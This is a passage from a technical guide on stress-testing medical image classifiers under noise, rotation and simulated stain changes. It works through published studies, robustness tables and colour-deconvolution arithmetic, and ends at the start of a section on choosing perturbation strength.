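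Frequency content only partly explains how training on noise affects accuracy under other corruptions. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on noise with the same average frequency content as simulated fog. Under the heaviest fog, this network's accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for the standard network. Fog lightens a picture in a structured way, which random noise with the same frequencies does not reproduce.

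As with grayscale conversion, a drop in performance under noise can have two explanations. The network may rely on faint traces of a scanner's sharpening or compression, which would be a flaw, or on the texture of chromatin, the material inside a nucleus, which pathologists also use. Here too, pathologists can help determine which explanation is right by diagnosing the altered images.

Noise can be compared with blur, which *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) notes also acts on high frequencies, by weakening features such as edges. Blur only removes detail, whereas noise also adds false detail, so a classifier that fails under noise but not under blur is probably reacting to the false detail.

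### Same measured quality, different accuracy

In *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification of Scaphoid Fracture*, Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested a network for detecting fractures of the scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist. The test set was 640 X-rays, cropped to the bone and resized to 240 by 240 pixels. The network takes three channels, so each channel received a copy of the same grey image.

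Lin and colleagues added either grey or colour Gaussian noise after resizing the images. Grey noise used the same random numbers in all three channels, while colour noise used separate random numbers for each. The two versions had nearly the same PSNR at every strength, because PSNR averages the squared errors regardless of whether they match across channels. The network's accuracy on clean images was 92.0%.

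| Standard deviation (grey levels) | PSNR (dB) | Accuracy, grey noise (%) | Accuracy, colour noise (%) | Colour noise, predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 91.5 |
| 2 | 42.0 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 90.8 |
| 3 | 38.5 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 89.6 |
| 4 | 36.1 | 84.2 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
| 5 | 34.1 | 81.7 | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| 6 | 32.6 | 77.3 | 82.2 | 85.6 |

Lin and colleagues suggest that colour noise did less harm because the network's training images were all grey. The resizing arithmetic offers a simpler explanation. If the network gives the three channels equal weight, their independent errors partly cancel and the noise shrinks by a factor of √3. Colour noise with a standard deviation of 6 should then act like grey noise of about 3.5. The last column of the table applies this rule by interpolating between the grey-noise results, and its predictions are within about half a point of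 the measured accuracy up to a standard deviation of 4. At 5 and 6 the network did worse than predicted, so strong colour noise probably does some additional harm.

Grey noise is the relevant test for X-rays because an X-ray detector records one value per pixel and so cannot produce noise that differs between the channels. Using a library function that draws separate noise for each channel would have overestimated this network's robustness by five points at the highest setting. Colour noise is the better starting point for colour cameras, whose sensors record the colours separately.

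Noise can cause mainly false alarms or mainly missed cases, so a report should give sensitivity and specificity as well as accuracy. In the fracture study, grey noise of 6 raised false alarms from 25 to 110 but missed fractures only from 26 to 35, as calculated from the study's precision and recall. In the malaria test, stronger noise mainly caused missed parasites.

PSNR also failed to predict the effect of blur. The heaviest blur left a PSNR of 34.8 dB, slightly better than grey noise of 5, but accuracy fell to 72.0%, compared with 81.7% for the noise. A fracture can be a thin line, which blur erases. Lin and colleagues found a strong linear relation between measured image quality and accuracy across most of their altered images, but pooling several kinds of damage hides differences like this one.

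### What rotation does to the pixels

Rotating an image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees moves its pixels without changing their values, so rotating it back restores it exactly. If a classifier's prediction changes after such a rotation, only the orientation can be responsible.

Rotation by other angles changes pixel values as well as positions. For each pixel of the rotated image, the program calculates which point of the original belongs there. That point usually falls between pixels, so the program blends the nearest ones, a step called interpolation. A point midway between four pixels gets their average, as in the resizing example. Rotation by 10° therefore also softens the image slightly and weakens any noise in it.

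The corners are a bigger problem. When a square image turns inside its own frame, parts of it leave the frame and empty triangles appear in the corners, which the program usually fills with black. For an angle θ between 0° and 90°, the filled share of the frame is

sin 2θ / (1 + sin θ + cos θ)²

Rotating a square image within a fixed frame leaves black triangles in the corners, which cover 7% of the frame at 10°, 15% at 30° and 17% at 45°. The frame cuts off an equal area of the original image. In a tissue patch, that area might contain the only tumour cells, in which case the label would no longer be correct. The black triangles also look unlike anything on a slide, where areas without tissue are nearly white.

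In a whole-slide image, the tissue continues beyond the edge of the patch, so a rotated patch needs no artificial fill in its corners. To rotate a 224-pixel square patch by 45°, the tester can cut out a 317-pixel square, rotate it and keep the central 224 pixels. The corners then show tissue from outside the original patch, so the label should describe the centre of the patch.

If no larger image exists, the tester can cover everything outside a central circle in both the rotated and unrotated images. The circle keeps 79% of the square and contains the same tissue at every angle. The tester can also paint the black triangles onto unrotated images. If accuracy falls as far as it did with rotation, the triangles probably caused the drop. To check the effect of interpolation, the tester can rotate a large cut-out by 10°, rotate it back and then crop it, which leaves the image upright but interpolated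 twice.

### When orientation carries information

Tissue on a slide has no correct orientation, so a tester can rotate patches and compare a classifier's predictions without labels. If the predictions differ across the four quarter turns of one patch, at least one must be wrong, although matching predictions aren't necessarily right. A hospital could run this check on its own slides before a pathologist has annotated them.

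Chest X-rays are different because radiographers normally take them in a standard orientation and gravity affects what they show. In a standing patient, fluid around the lungs collects at the bottom and free air rises. The heart normally points to the patient's left. A half turn of the image puts the fluid at the top and the heart on the wrong side, so a classifier that uses these facts will rightly respond to the turn. A tilt of a few degrees is a fairer test, since a patient may lean slightly. A quarter turn mainly tests whether the system can handle an image stored sideways.

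Written characters keep their meaning only under small rotations. The tester therefore has to choose angles that suit the images, and test the full 360 degrees only where every orientation is equally valid.

### Random and worst-case angles in photographs

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) measured how much small rotations could reduce neural networks' accuracy. They rotated handwritten digits and photographs by up to 30° in either direction. In one test, they chose a random angle for each image. In the other, they tried 31 evenly spaced angles and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every angle.

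| Test set | Unrotated (%) | Random angle (%) | Correct at all 31 angles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99.3 | 95.7 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 92.6 | 75.4 | 24.7 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 76.0 | 67.9 | 45.0 |

The random-angle figure estimates accuracy if tilts of up to 30° are equally common. The last column gives the share of images that the network classifies correctly at every tested tilt. On ImageNet, a random rotation lowered accuracy by only eight points, but the network misclassified many more images at one or more angles.

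The angles that caused errors were scattered, so a network could classify an image correctly at two angles and fail at one between them. Testing only at 0°, 15° and 30° can therefore miss errors. Trying many angles takes little compute when rotation is the only change, because only one number varies. Most other perturbations that testers search for a worst case have more numbers to vary.

Engstrom and colleagues filled the corners with black and checked whether lost image content explained the errors. They placed the photographs on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on these padded images. The share of ImageNet photographs classified correctly at every angle fell to 23.8%, so cropping was not the main cause. But the canvas added a new cue, because the photograph always formed an upright square on black during training, and rotation tilted that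 square.

They also tried filling the corners with a mirror image of the adjacent part of the picture. Networks trained with one kind of fill did significantly worse when tested with the other. Because the fill can affect the result as well as the orientation, a report should state which fill the tester used.

### Current encoders

These networks are old, and most pathology classifiers are now built on a foundation model. *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, July 2026) compared five tissue encoders with Inception-v3, an older network trained on ordinary photographs. It measured how much an image's features, the list of numbers an encoder produces for it, changed after a quarter turn. A quarter turn needs no fill or interpolation, so neither can explain the differences.

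The first column below gives the cosine similarity between features before and after rotation, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The other columns compare the features of 1,000 tissue images before and after each perturbation. Bhat and colleagues scaled these scores separately for each encoder, from 0 for its least disruptive of 25 perturbations to 1 for its most disruptive, so they can be compared along a row but not between encoders.

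| Encoder | Similarity after quarter turn | Disruption: quarter turn | Disruption: mirroring | Disruption: impulse noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Virchow2 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| UNI2-h | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Mirroring an image and rotating it by 90 degrees both only rearrange its pixels, but rotation was clearly more disruptive for every encoder except CONCH. This is probably because common training methods mirror images at random but don't always rotate them. In Bhat and colleagues' figures, noise was the most disruptive perturbation for every encoder except Prov-GigaPath, for which it was JPEG compression, although they write that noise was the most disruptive for every encoder.

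Elphick, Turajlic and Yang (2024), in *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?*, tested twelve tissue encoders on images rotated in steps of 15°. For each patch of kidney tissue, they found the ten patches with the most similar features, then rotated all the patches and repeated the search. On average, 85% of these neighbours stayed the same with PathDino and 53% with Virchow. Encoders trained with rotation did better, but they also differed from the others in other ways, so it is unclear how much of their advantage came from rotation.

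Agreement was worst at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Elphick and colleagues attribute this to slight differences in the corners of the patches. This is plausible, though the corners make up 17% of the frame at those angles, so the differences are larger than "slight" suggests. Phikon-v2 had the largest change in feature direction in this study and the lowest similarity in Bhat and colleagues' quarter-turn test, so its sensitivity can't come from the corners alone.

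A change in features doesn't necessarily change the diagnosis, because the small classifier on top may not use the features that changed. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) measured classification directly in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*. They trained simple classifiers on twelve frozen tissue encoders and averaged the AUC over a range of perturbation severities. The average was about 0.8 to 1.0 for blur, rotation, cropping and zoom, but only about 0.4 to 0.6 for noise, brightness changes and JPEG compression.

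That gap exaggerates the difference between noise and rotation. Yajnik and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of each perturbation for each image. The search for noise could use the model's gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the error, while the search for rotation tried random values. An AUC below 0.5 means that a classifier tends to rank cases backwards. Random noise can hide the evidence and push the AUC towards 0.5, but it should not push it lower, so the lowest averages probably reflect the search. Noise and rotation also lack a common scale of severity. Lin and colleagues point out that PSNR compares images pixel by pixel and so can't measure a rotation.

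General-purpose encoders are also sensitive to rotation. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) rotated written characters and found that their features in three widely used encoders, CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, became less similar to those of the unrotated characters at larger angles. DINOv2's features changed most. This sensitivity is a weakness for tissue images, but it may be useful for characters, because an encoder that ignored rotation would confuse a "d" with a "p".

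*What DINO saw* (2026) measured how rotation affects a simple model that uses DINOv2's features to outline objects in photographs. Rotating the photographs by exactly 90 degrees reduced the average overlap between the model's outlines and the correct ones from 0.76 to 0.46, even though the features were rotated back before the model used them. Shifting the photographs sideways, with the part cut off at one edge moved to the other, hardly changed the overlap. Outlining is harder than classification and photographs have an upright position, so the size of the drop may be different for tissue classifiers.

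### Networks with the symmetry built in

Developers can design a network so that rotation has a predictable effect, instead of training it on rotated images. A network f is invariant to a rotation R if f(Rx) = f(x), meaning that rotating the image doesn't change the answer. A layer f is equivariant if f(Rx) = Rf(x), meaning that rotating the image rotates the layer's output. Classifiers usually need equivariant layers first and an invariant answer at the end.

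A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, each of which responds to a pattern such as a vertical edge. One design, based on groups of rotations, applies every filter in four orientations and keeps all four response maps. If the image makes a quarter turn, the maps turn and swap places but their values stay the same, so the average or maximum over all positions and orientations doesn't change. This holds only for quarter turns unless the developer adds more orientations, which takes more memory.

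Another design uses ring-shaped filters, whose weights depend only on the distance from the centre, so rotating a filter by any angle doesn't change it, apart from small errors due to the square pixel grid. However, a ring filter responds the same way to vertical and horizontal edges. In *Equi-ViT*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested both designs on patches of colorectal tissue in nine classes, rotated in steps of 10°. They did not rotate or mirror any training images.

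| Network | Built-in symmetry | Original (%) | Rotated, average (%) | Spread across angles (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | None | 93.7 | 87.3 | 5.1 |
| E(2)-WRN16 | Rotation group | 93.8 | 92.5 | 3.5 |
| GMR-R18 | Rings | 95.6 | 95.2 | 0.2 |
| Standard transformer | None | 88.2 | 83.1 | 6.9 |
| E(2) ViT | Rotation group, first stage | 85.5 | 74.5 | 5.1 |
| Equi-ViT | Rings, first stage | 87.0 | 86.8 | 0.6 |

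GMR-R18 lost almost nothing on the same rotated images as the other networks, so the images still contained enough information to classify them. ResNet18's six-point loss therefore came from how that network responded to the images, and it may have responded to their corners as well as their orientation.

The last three networks are vision transformers, the type behind most current foundation models. A transformer cuts the image into small squares, turns each into a list of numbers and relates the squares to one another. Chen and colleagues built the symmetry only into the step that encodes the squares. Ring filters made the results far more stable, but the group version did worse than the standard transformer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the group version's restriction to certain angles. The ring design was sensitive to its settings. With a single large ring filter instead of two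 smaller ones in sequence, accuracy on rotated images fell to 74.3%.

The comparison favours the special designs, because many developers of tissue classifiers do rotate their training images. It also covers only one dataset, and even on rotated images Equi-ViT was less accurate than the ordinary ResNet18, though only by half a point. For a network that is fully equivariant to quarter turns, a quarter-turn test can reveal a programming error but little else. Intermediate angles are more informative if the tester controls for interpolation and fill.

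## How can a change of stain be simulated?

To simulate a change of stain, a program estimates the amount of each dye at every pixel, changes those amounts or the dyes' colours, and recalculates the image. Unlike a quarter turn, a change of stain has no exact definition, so the result depends on a simplified model of how dyed tissue absorbs light and on how well the program has measured the dyes.

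### Optical density

Each layer of dye absorbs the same share of the light that reaches it. If one layer lets half the light through, two layers let through a quarter and three an eighth. The Beer-Lambert law expresses this as

I = I₀ exp(−ac)

where I₀ is the light that enters the tissue, I is the light that leaves it, c is the amount of dye in between and a is how strongly the dye absorbs light of that colour. Because of the exponential, an image's red, green and blue values are not proportional to the amount of dye. *Robust Automated Tumour Segmentation on Histological and Immunohistochemical Tissue Images* gives this as the reason why a program can't separate stains using the pixel values directly. Taking the logarithm solves the problem:

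OD = −ln(I/I₀) = ac

OD stands for optical density. *Color Normalization in Breast Cancer Immunohistochemistry Images Based on Sparse Stain Separation* applies the formula to each colour channel, so every pixel has three optical densities. I₀ is the value of bare glass, usually taken to be 255 in software. Doubling the dye doubles the optical density, and where two dyes overlap, their optical densities add.

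### Taking one pixel apart

A dye absorbs red, green and blue light in fixed proportions, which make up its stain vector. Widely used values are (0.65, 0.70, 0.29) for haematoxylin and (0.07, 0.99, 0.11) for eosin. Haematoxylin absorbs red and green and lets most of the blue through, so it looks blue-purple. Eosin absorbs almost nothing but green, which leaves pink. For a pixel with an amount h of haematoxylin and e of eosin, the optical densities are:

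- red: 0.65h + 0.07e
- green: 0.70h + 0.99e
- blue: 0.29h + 0.11e

Suppose a pixel in a nucleus has a hematoxylin amount of h = 1.0 and an eosin amount of e = 0.3. Its optical densities in red, green and blue are 0.671, 0.997 and 0.323. The red value is 255 × exp(−0.671), or about 130. The same formula gives about 94 for green and 185 for blue, so the pixel is a muted purple.

A stress test starts from the pixel values, so the program has to run this calculation backwards. Ruifrok and Johnston proposed the method, colour deconvolution, in 2001. *Automatic extraction of cell nuclei from H&E-stained histopathological images* describes it as multiplying the optical densities by the inverse of a matrix that holds the stain vectors. For the pixel (130, 94, 185), the densities are 0.674, 0.998 and 0.321. Solving the red and green equations gives h = 1.00 and e = 0.30. With those amounts, the blue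 density should be 0.324, and the gap of 0.003 comes from rounding the pixel values. The gap can be much larger in a real image. The part of a pixel's colour that no mixture of the two dyes explains is called the residual.

To increase haematoxylin by 20%, the program sets h to 1.2. The densities become 0.801, 1.137 and 0.381, and the pixel becomes (114, 82, 174). The table compares this change with others, and includes a pixel of pink tissue that contains only eosin (e = 0.5).

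| Change | Nucleus | Pink tissue | Bare glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (130, 94, 185) | (246, 155, 241) | (255, 255, 255) |
| 20% more haematoxylin | (114, 82, 174) | (246, 155, 241) | (255, 255, 255) |
| 20% more eosin | (130, 89, 183) | (245, 141, 239) | (255, 255, 255) |
| Brightness × 0.88 | (114, 83, 163) | (216, 136, 212) | (224, 224, 224) |

Lowering the brightness to 0.88 changes the nucleus's red and green values almost exactly as the extra haematoxylin does, but it lowers the blue value by 11 more levels. It also darkens the pink tissue and greys the glass, which extra haematoxylin does not affect. In optical density, the brightness change adds 0.13 to all three channels of every pixel. The extra haematoxylin adds 0.13 to red, 0.14 to green and 0.06 to blue, and only where haematoxylin was already present.

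### Finding the dyes' colours

The same stain vectors don't suit every slide. According to *Stain Deconvolution Using Statistical Analysis of Multi-Resolution Stain Colour Representation*, a stain's colour can vary with its manufacturer, the room temperature and the exposure time. *New Colors for Histology* also argues that Ruifrok and Johnston's standard values don't suit every slide stained with haematoxylin and DAB, a brown dye.

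In 2009, Macenko and colleagues published a way to estimate the stain vectors from the image itself. The method treats each pixel as a point whose coordinates are its three optical densities. If every pixel is a mixture of two dyes, the points lie on a plane through the origin. A singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the points spread most, locates that plane. The points form a fan within the plane, with the pixels richest in haematoxylin along one edge and those richest in eosin along the other. The method takes the directions near the two edges as the stain vectors, ignoring the outermost pixels so that a few odd colours don't determine the result.

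The estimate depends on what the image contains. A patch of connective tissue with hardly any nuclei has no true haematoxylin edge, so the program would label some other colour as haematoxylin. Combining several patches from each slide is safer.

The estimated vectors can also be much closer together than the standard ones. The two vectors in the worked example are 39° apart, but Schoenpflug and colleagues found angles between 5.1° and 23.6° when they measured 738 bowel-cancer slides with Macenko's method. One likely reason is that few real pixels contain only one dye, so the edges of the fan do not reach the pure colours.

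When the angle between the two vectors is small, the program can fit a slight change of colour only with a large rise in one dye and a large fall in the other. An error in a pixel's optical density can be multiplied by up to 1.6 in the amount of a dye at 39°, and by up to about 11 at 5.1°. The errors in the two dyes cancel if the program rebuilds the pixel with the same vectors, but not if it uses different ones. A simulated change of dye colour is therefore less reliable on slides where the original colours are hard to tell apart.

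### Where the law is only approximate

The Beer-Lambert law is exact for light of a single wavelength, but each channel of a colour camera collects a broad band of wavelengths. Haub and Meckel (2015) simulated typical equipment in *A Model based Survey of Colour Deconvolution in Diagnostic Brightfield Microscopy* and calculated that mixed wavelengths make colour deconvolution errors ten times higher.

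For example, suppose half of a channel's light has a wavelength at which a = 0.5, and the other half has one at which a = 1.5. One unit of dye lets 41% of the light through, an optical density of 0.88. Two units let 21% through, a density of 1.57 instead of 1.76, because the first unit has already absorbed most of the light at the second wavelength. A program that doubled the first density would give the pixel a value of 44, whereas a real camera would record 53. A simulation that adds a lot of dye therefore tends to make dense nuclei too dark.

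The law also assumes that tissue only absorbs light. *A Method for Unsupervised Semi-Quantification of Inmunohistochemical Staining with Beta Divergences* notes that researchers use optical density as a quick approximation even when the specimen scatters some light.

The brightness curve in image files distorts stain changes less than it distorts brightness jitter. If the curve is a simple power, the logarithm turns it into one constant factor on every optical density, so the dyes' densities still add up and a 20% increase in dye still raises its density by 20%. The value chosen for bare glass matters more. If a scanner records clean glass as 240 and the program uses 255, the program calculates a density of 0.06 in every channel. With the vectors above, this is counted as about 0.1 units of haematoxylin, so every later change of haematoxylin also tints the glass. Measuring the value of bare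 glass on each slide avoids this.

### Random and fixed changes

The developer must still choose how much to change the stain. One option is random jitter, which draws a multiplier α and an offset β for each dye and replaces the amount c with αc + β. Developers use this mainly in training, to add variety. In a test it has the same drawback as random brightness, since the average can hide opposite errors. The offset also adds dye where there was none. For example, an eosin offset of 0.05 turns white glass a faint pink (254, 243, 254).

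Drawing stain colour and amount independently can also produce combinations that laboratories rarely make. In PLISM, the two varied together. The staining recipes designed to give haematoxylin and eosin distinct colours also made both stains paler, with a median haematoxylin intensity of 1.58, compared with 2.10 for the recipes that gave similar colours.

A tester can reject implausible draws by comparing them with real slides. *2 million histopathology stain vectors including Hematoxylin & Eosin color variations* is a public database made for this purpose, with vectors from over two million patches. Schoenpflug and colleagues object that such collections lack stain intensities and don't record how a laboratory prepared each slide. A tester can therefore use the database to check whether a colour is plausible, but not whether the amount of dye is.

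Fixed multipliers are easier to repeat and interpret. In *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed haematoxylin by 10% and eosin by 15% in either direction in images of gastric cancer. They measured how well a network outlined the types of tissue (segmentation) using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that both the network and the expert marked, divided by the sum of the areas each marked. The coefficient fell from 0.847 to 0.823 when they changed haematoxylin and to 0.812 when they changed eosin.

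The abstract reports a fall of only 2.4%, which matches the haematoxylin result, but omits the larger fall of 3.5 points under the eosin change. The eosin fall was probably larger because Feng and colleagues changed that dye by more. The loss per 1% of change was almost the same for both dyes (0.24 and 0.23 points). They report one figure for each dye, which averages the effects of increasing and decreasing it.

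Three problems limit what we can learn about staining from this test. First, its changes were small. In the worked pixel, 10% more haematoxylin gives (122, 88, 179), and 15% more eosin lowers the green by only four levels. By comparison, the two groups of recipes in PLISM differ by a third in haematoxylin and by 30% in eosin. Second, Feng and colleagues applied Macenko's method to give all their images a common stain. If they changed the dyes after that step, they measured small departures from a standard appearance that a laboratory's own slides may not have. If they changed the dyes before it, the step would have undone most of the change. Third, they attribute the starting score of 0.847 to Swin-T, a network that they otherwise use to classify images. DeepLabV3+, their segmentation network, has the same score and margin of error, so it is unclear which network they tested.

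Whether a given percentage change is realistic also depends on how dark the slide already is. Increasing haematoxylin by ten per cent leaves a very pale slide paler than most, but can make a very dark one darker than any a laboratory would produce.

### Copying the stain of another image

The program can instead measure the stain vectors and intensities of a second image and apply them to the test image. Developers use the same method in stain normalization to make a new slide look more like the training slides, while the tester uses it to make a familiar slide look less like them.

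The reference image should come from a real laboratory, and some collections keep conditions other than staining largely constant. *Staining normalization in histopathology* describes one in which 66 laboratories in 11 countries received unstained sections, all 3 micrometres thick, and stained them with their usual H&E routine. The organizers scanned every slide on the same scanner. The slides therefore differ mainly in staining, which makes them good references for a staining test.

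Matching a test image to a single reference image changes several stain properties at once. The reference may have darker nuclei, paler eosin and bluer haematoxylin than the test image, so if the classifier fails, the tester can't tell which difference was responsible. A reference with an unusual mix of tissue can also give wrong stain vectors.

Generative recolouring replaces the physical model with a neural network that learns to redraw images from one laboratory in the style of another. *Staining normalization in histopathology* includes two such networks in its comparison of normalization methods. CycleGAN learns from two separate collections of images, while pix2pix needs pairs that show the same tissue in both styles. Such a network can learn colour changes that no stain vector describes, such as a tint that affects only dark areas. But nothing in the method ties a pixel's new colour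 to its old one, so the network can also alter, add or remove small structures such as nuclei, and the perturbation may not be label-preserving. Its strength is also hard to control, because the tester chooses a style instead of an amount of dye.

### Targets from a library of measured stains

In August 2026, Schoenpflug and colleagues published a protocol that keeps the physical model but takes its targets from measured slides. The measurements come from PLISM, which *Large-scale histological image dataset toward stain and device-agnostic models* describes as a resource for testing and improving robustness. Schoenpflug and colleagues left out the six smartphones among its 13 imaging devices and kept the seven slide scanners. With 11 staining conditions, this gave 77 combinations, each with 3,417 matching patches.

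The first step of the protocol is to choose the targets. For each of the 77 combinations, Schoenpflug and colleagues estimated the two stain vectors and the intensity of each dye. They measured intensity as the 95th percentile of the dye amount across pixels, which describes well-stained tissue and ignores extremes such as blood. They then picked four combinations: the palest, the darkest, and those with the most distinct and the most similar dye colours.

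The second step is to measure the test slides. For each slide, they took ten patches that passed quality checks and used the median result. Where blood or other unusual colours distorted the estimate, they adjusted the checks by hand until the vectors matched the look of the slide.

The third step is to rebuild each slide with the target values and run the classifier. In the two intensity conditions, the program changed the amounts of dye and kept the slide's own colours. In the two colour conditions, it replaced the colours and kept the amounts.

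These conditions set a fixed target, so the size and direction of the change depend on the slide. A slide with a haematoxylin intensity of 3.10 loses almost four fifths of it under the "low intensity" condition, where the target is 0.68, while the palest slide in the test set, at 0.57, gets slightly darker. Similarly, the "distinct colours" target of 15.9° brings the dyes closer together on slides where they were further apart than that. The test set went up to 23.6°, so PLISM doesn't cover the full variety of ordinary slides.

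The library also shows that stain values measured from an image depend on the scanner as well as the staining. Schoenpflug and colleagues report that the angle between the dyes varied more between staining conditions than between scanners, while intensity varied slightly more between scanners. Changing the intensity therefore imitates a change of scanner about as much as a change of staining conditions.

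### What 306 models did

Schoenpflug and colleagues used the protocol to test classifiers for microsatellite instability, a build-up of errors in short, repeated stretches of DNA. It occurs when tumour cells lose a DNA repair system. The test set had one slide from each of 738 patients with bowel cancer. The labels came from DNA tests or from stains for the repair proteins, so changing the H&E image could not make a label wrong, although it could remove the evidence for that label from the image.

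They trained 300 of the models themselves, on slides from another collection. In each model, one of three frozen foundation models (UNI2-h, H-Optimus-1 or Virchow2) encoded the patches of a slide, and a small network weighted the patches and combined them into one score. The 100 models for each encoder differed in their random starting values, the split of the training data, one training setting and the hospitals left out. The other six were public models from two earlier studies.

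On the original slides, the models' AUC ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. The measure of robustness was the difference between a model's highest and lowest AUC across five conditions (the original slides and the four simulations). This difference ranged from 0.007 for the most robust model to 0.079 for the least robust.

The table gives the results by condition. Changes are relative to the original slides, in hundredths of AUC. The top ten are the models with an AUC above 0.90 on the original slides and a range below 0.03.

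| Condition | Target | Models that did best here | Median change, all 306 | Largest fall, all 306 | Median change, top ten | Largest fall, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original slides | – | 65 | – | – | – | – |
| Low intensity | Haematoxylin 0.68, eosin 0.63 | 30 | −0.50 | 4.50 | −0.46 | 1.08 |
| High intensity | Haematoxylin 3.22, eosin 2.02 | 127 | +0.12 | 4.36 | +0.50 | 0.37 |
| Distinct colours | Dyes 15.9° apart | 51 | −0.07 | 3.17 | +0.24 | 0.20 |
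| Similar colours | Dyes 5.0° apart | 33 | −0.57 | 7.78 | −0.32 | 1.87 |

The typical model's score barely changed, although the darkest target has almost five times as much haematoxylin as the palest. Individual models varied much more, and one lost almost eight points when the dyes had similar colours, so the choice of model matters more than the choice of stain. The top ten models lost less than two points under any condition, so the large falls were caused by weaknesses in particular models rather than by information lost from the images.

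Pale slides and similar colours both lowered the median, which makes sense because both make nuclei stand out less from their surroundings. Dark slides raised it slightly. But every condition was the best for at least 30 models, so a laboratory can't assume that its own model follows this pattern.

Across all 306 models, the correlation between AUC and range was −0.28. A smaller range is better, so models with higher AUC tended to be slightly more robust. Schoenpflug and colleagues call this a weak inverse relationship between performance and robustness, which could be misread as a trade-off. AUC accounts for about 8% of the variation in range. The correlation was stronger among the UNI2-h models (−0.51) than the Virchow2 models (−0.36), and among the H-Optimus-1 models (−0.14) it could be due to chance. The 306 models are also not independent cases, because 300 of them share three encoders.

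The stain test may also separate models that look equal on clean slides. The top ten had AUCs between 0.902 and 0.911, too close to rank with 738 patients. Their ranges differed proportionally more, from 0.009 to 0.013 for the UNI2-h models and from 0.020 to 0.024 for the other three. Schoenpflug and colleagues conclude that the range distinguishes these models better than the AUC does. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for a UNI2-h model's range was typically 0.019 wide, which is larger than the range itself. The researchers also chose the ten partly for their small ranges on these same slides, so some of those ranges were probably small by chance and would be larger on other slides.

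### The effect of rebuilding the image

The four simulated versions differ from the original slides in more than their stain, because the program separates every pixel into components and recombines them. This affects the residual most. Where the residual is above 0.1, the program reduces it to a hundredth of its size, because an odd colour carried over into a new stain can look unnatural.

The cut can change a pixel a great deal even if the stain stays the same. For example, a grain of pigment might produce a brown pixel of (120, 80, 50). With the vectors from the worked example, its residual is about 1.19, because no mixture of haematoxylin and eosin absorbs that much blue light. The cut changes the pixel to (81, 73, 151), the blue-violet of a heavily stained nucleus. Less unusual pixels change too. A residual just over 0.1 corresponds to a difference of about 10% in the blue value, so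 two neighbouring pixels that had almost the same colour come out visibly different if they are on either side of the limit.

To measure how much this matters, the tester can rebuild each slide with its own stain vectors and intensities, so that only the processing changes, and run the models again. Schoenpflug and colleagues don't report such a control in the main text of their study, but their results give some reassurance. Only 65 of the 306 models did best on the original slides, which is about the one in five expected by chance with five conditions. If rebuilding alone did much harm, most models would have done best on the originals. Rebuilding could still have an effect of half a point, though, and none of the median changes in the table is much bigger than that.

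Rebuilding could also improve the results. In the intensity conditions, every slide receives the same target, which removes differences in darkness between patients. The AUC depends on how a model ranks patients, so if a model's score drifts with the darkness of the slide, making all slides equally dark could improve the AUC at any target intensity. This might partly explain why so many models did best at high intensity. To check, a tester could rebuild all the slides with the median intensity of the test set, which would make them equally dark without making them unusually dark or light.

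Comparing the low-intensity and high-intensity versions avoids both problems, because the program has rebuilt both versions and made both uniform. The top ten gained half a point at high intensity and lost about half a point at low intensity. The difference between these two results is better evidence about staining than either result alone.

### What two dyes leave out

The model of staining describes tissue as a mixture of two dyes. Blood, dead tissue and pigment don't fit because they have their own colours, as the brown pixel shows. They can distort the estimated vectors and then take on false colours in the rebuilt image. Schoenpflug and colleagues reduced the first problem with their quality checks, but say these areas may not look realistic in the simulated slides. This would be a serious fault when testing a classifier that has to recognize bleeding or melanoma, which often contains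 pigment.

Changing the colours of an image can simulate only part of the effect of section thickness. A 4-micrometre section has about a third more tissue in the light's path than a 3-micrometre one, so it holds about a third more of both dyes. The program can imitate this by multiplying both amounts by 1.33. But a thicker section also contains more overlapping nuclei and more out-of-focus tissue, which a colour change cannot add.

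Multiplication also fails to reproduce some staining errors. After an H&E slide has been in haematoxylin, laboratory staff wash out the excess, a step called differentiation. If they stop too early, haematoxylin remains in tissue that should be pink. Increasing the haematoxylin by 20% can't reproduce this, because areas with no haematoxylin would still have none. It would darken the nuclei and make them stand out more, when on the real slide they would stand out less. An offset would add haematoxylin everywhere, including on the glass, unless the program first marked out the tissue.

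Fixation and drying change the tissue as well as its colour. Cells can shrink or pull apart, and nuclei can look coarser or smoother in texture. A simulated stain keeps every edge where it was, which helps preserve the label and lets a tester attribute a failure to colour. However, a classifier that relies on texture may pass the test and still fail on slides from a laboratory that fixes its tissue differently.

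PLISM can be used to measure part of this gap because it contains the same tissue under different stains. A tester could take patches stained with one recipe, simulate a second recipe on them and compare the result with real patches stained that way. A section can take only one stain, so the real patches come from neighbouring sections and individual cells won't match. The tester can still compare the colours of nuclei, pink tissue and glass, and check whether a classifier gives the simulated and real patches similar scores.

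## How should the strength of a perturbation be set and the result scored?

The same classifier can pass or fail a stress test depending on how strong the tester makes the perturbation and which score they report. It is best to choose both before running the test, because afterwards it's easy to pick a combination that makes the model look good.

### Choosing the strength

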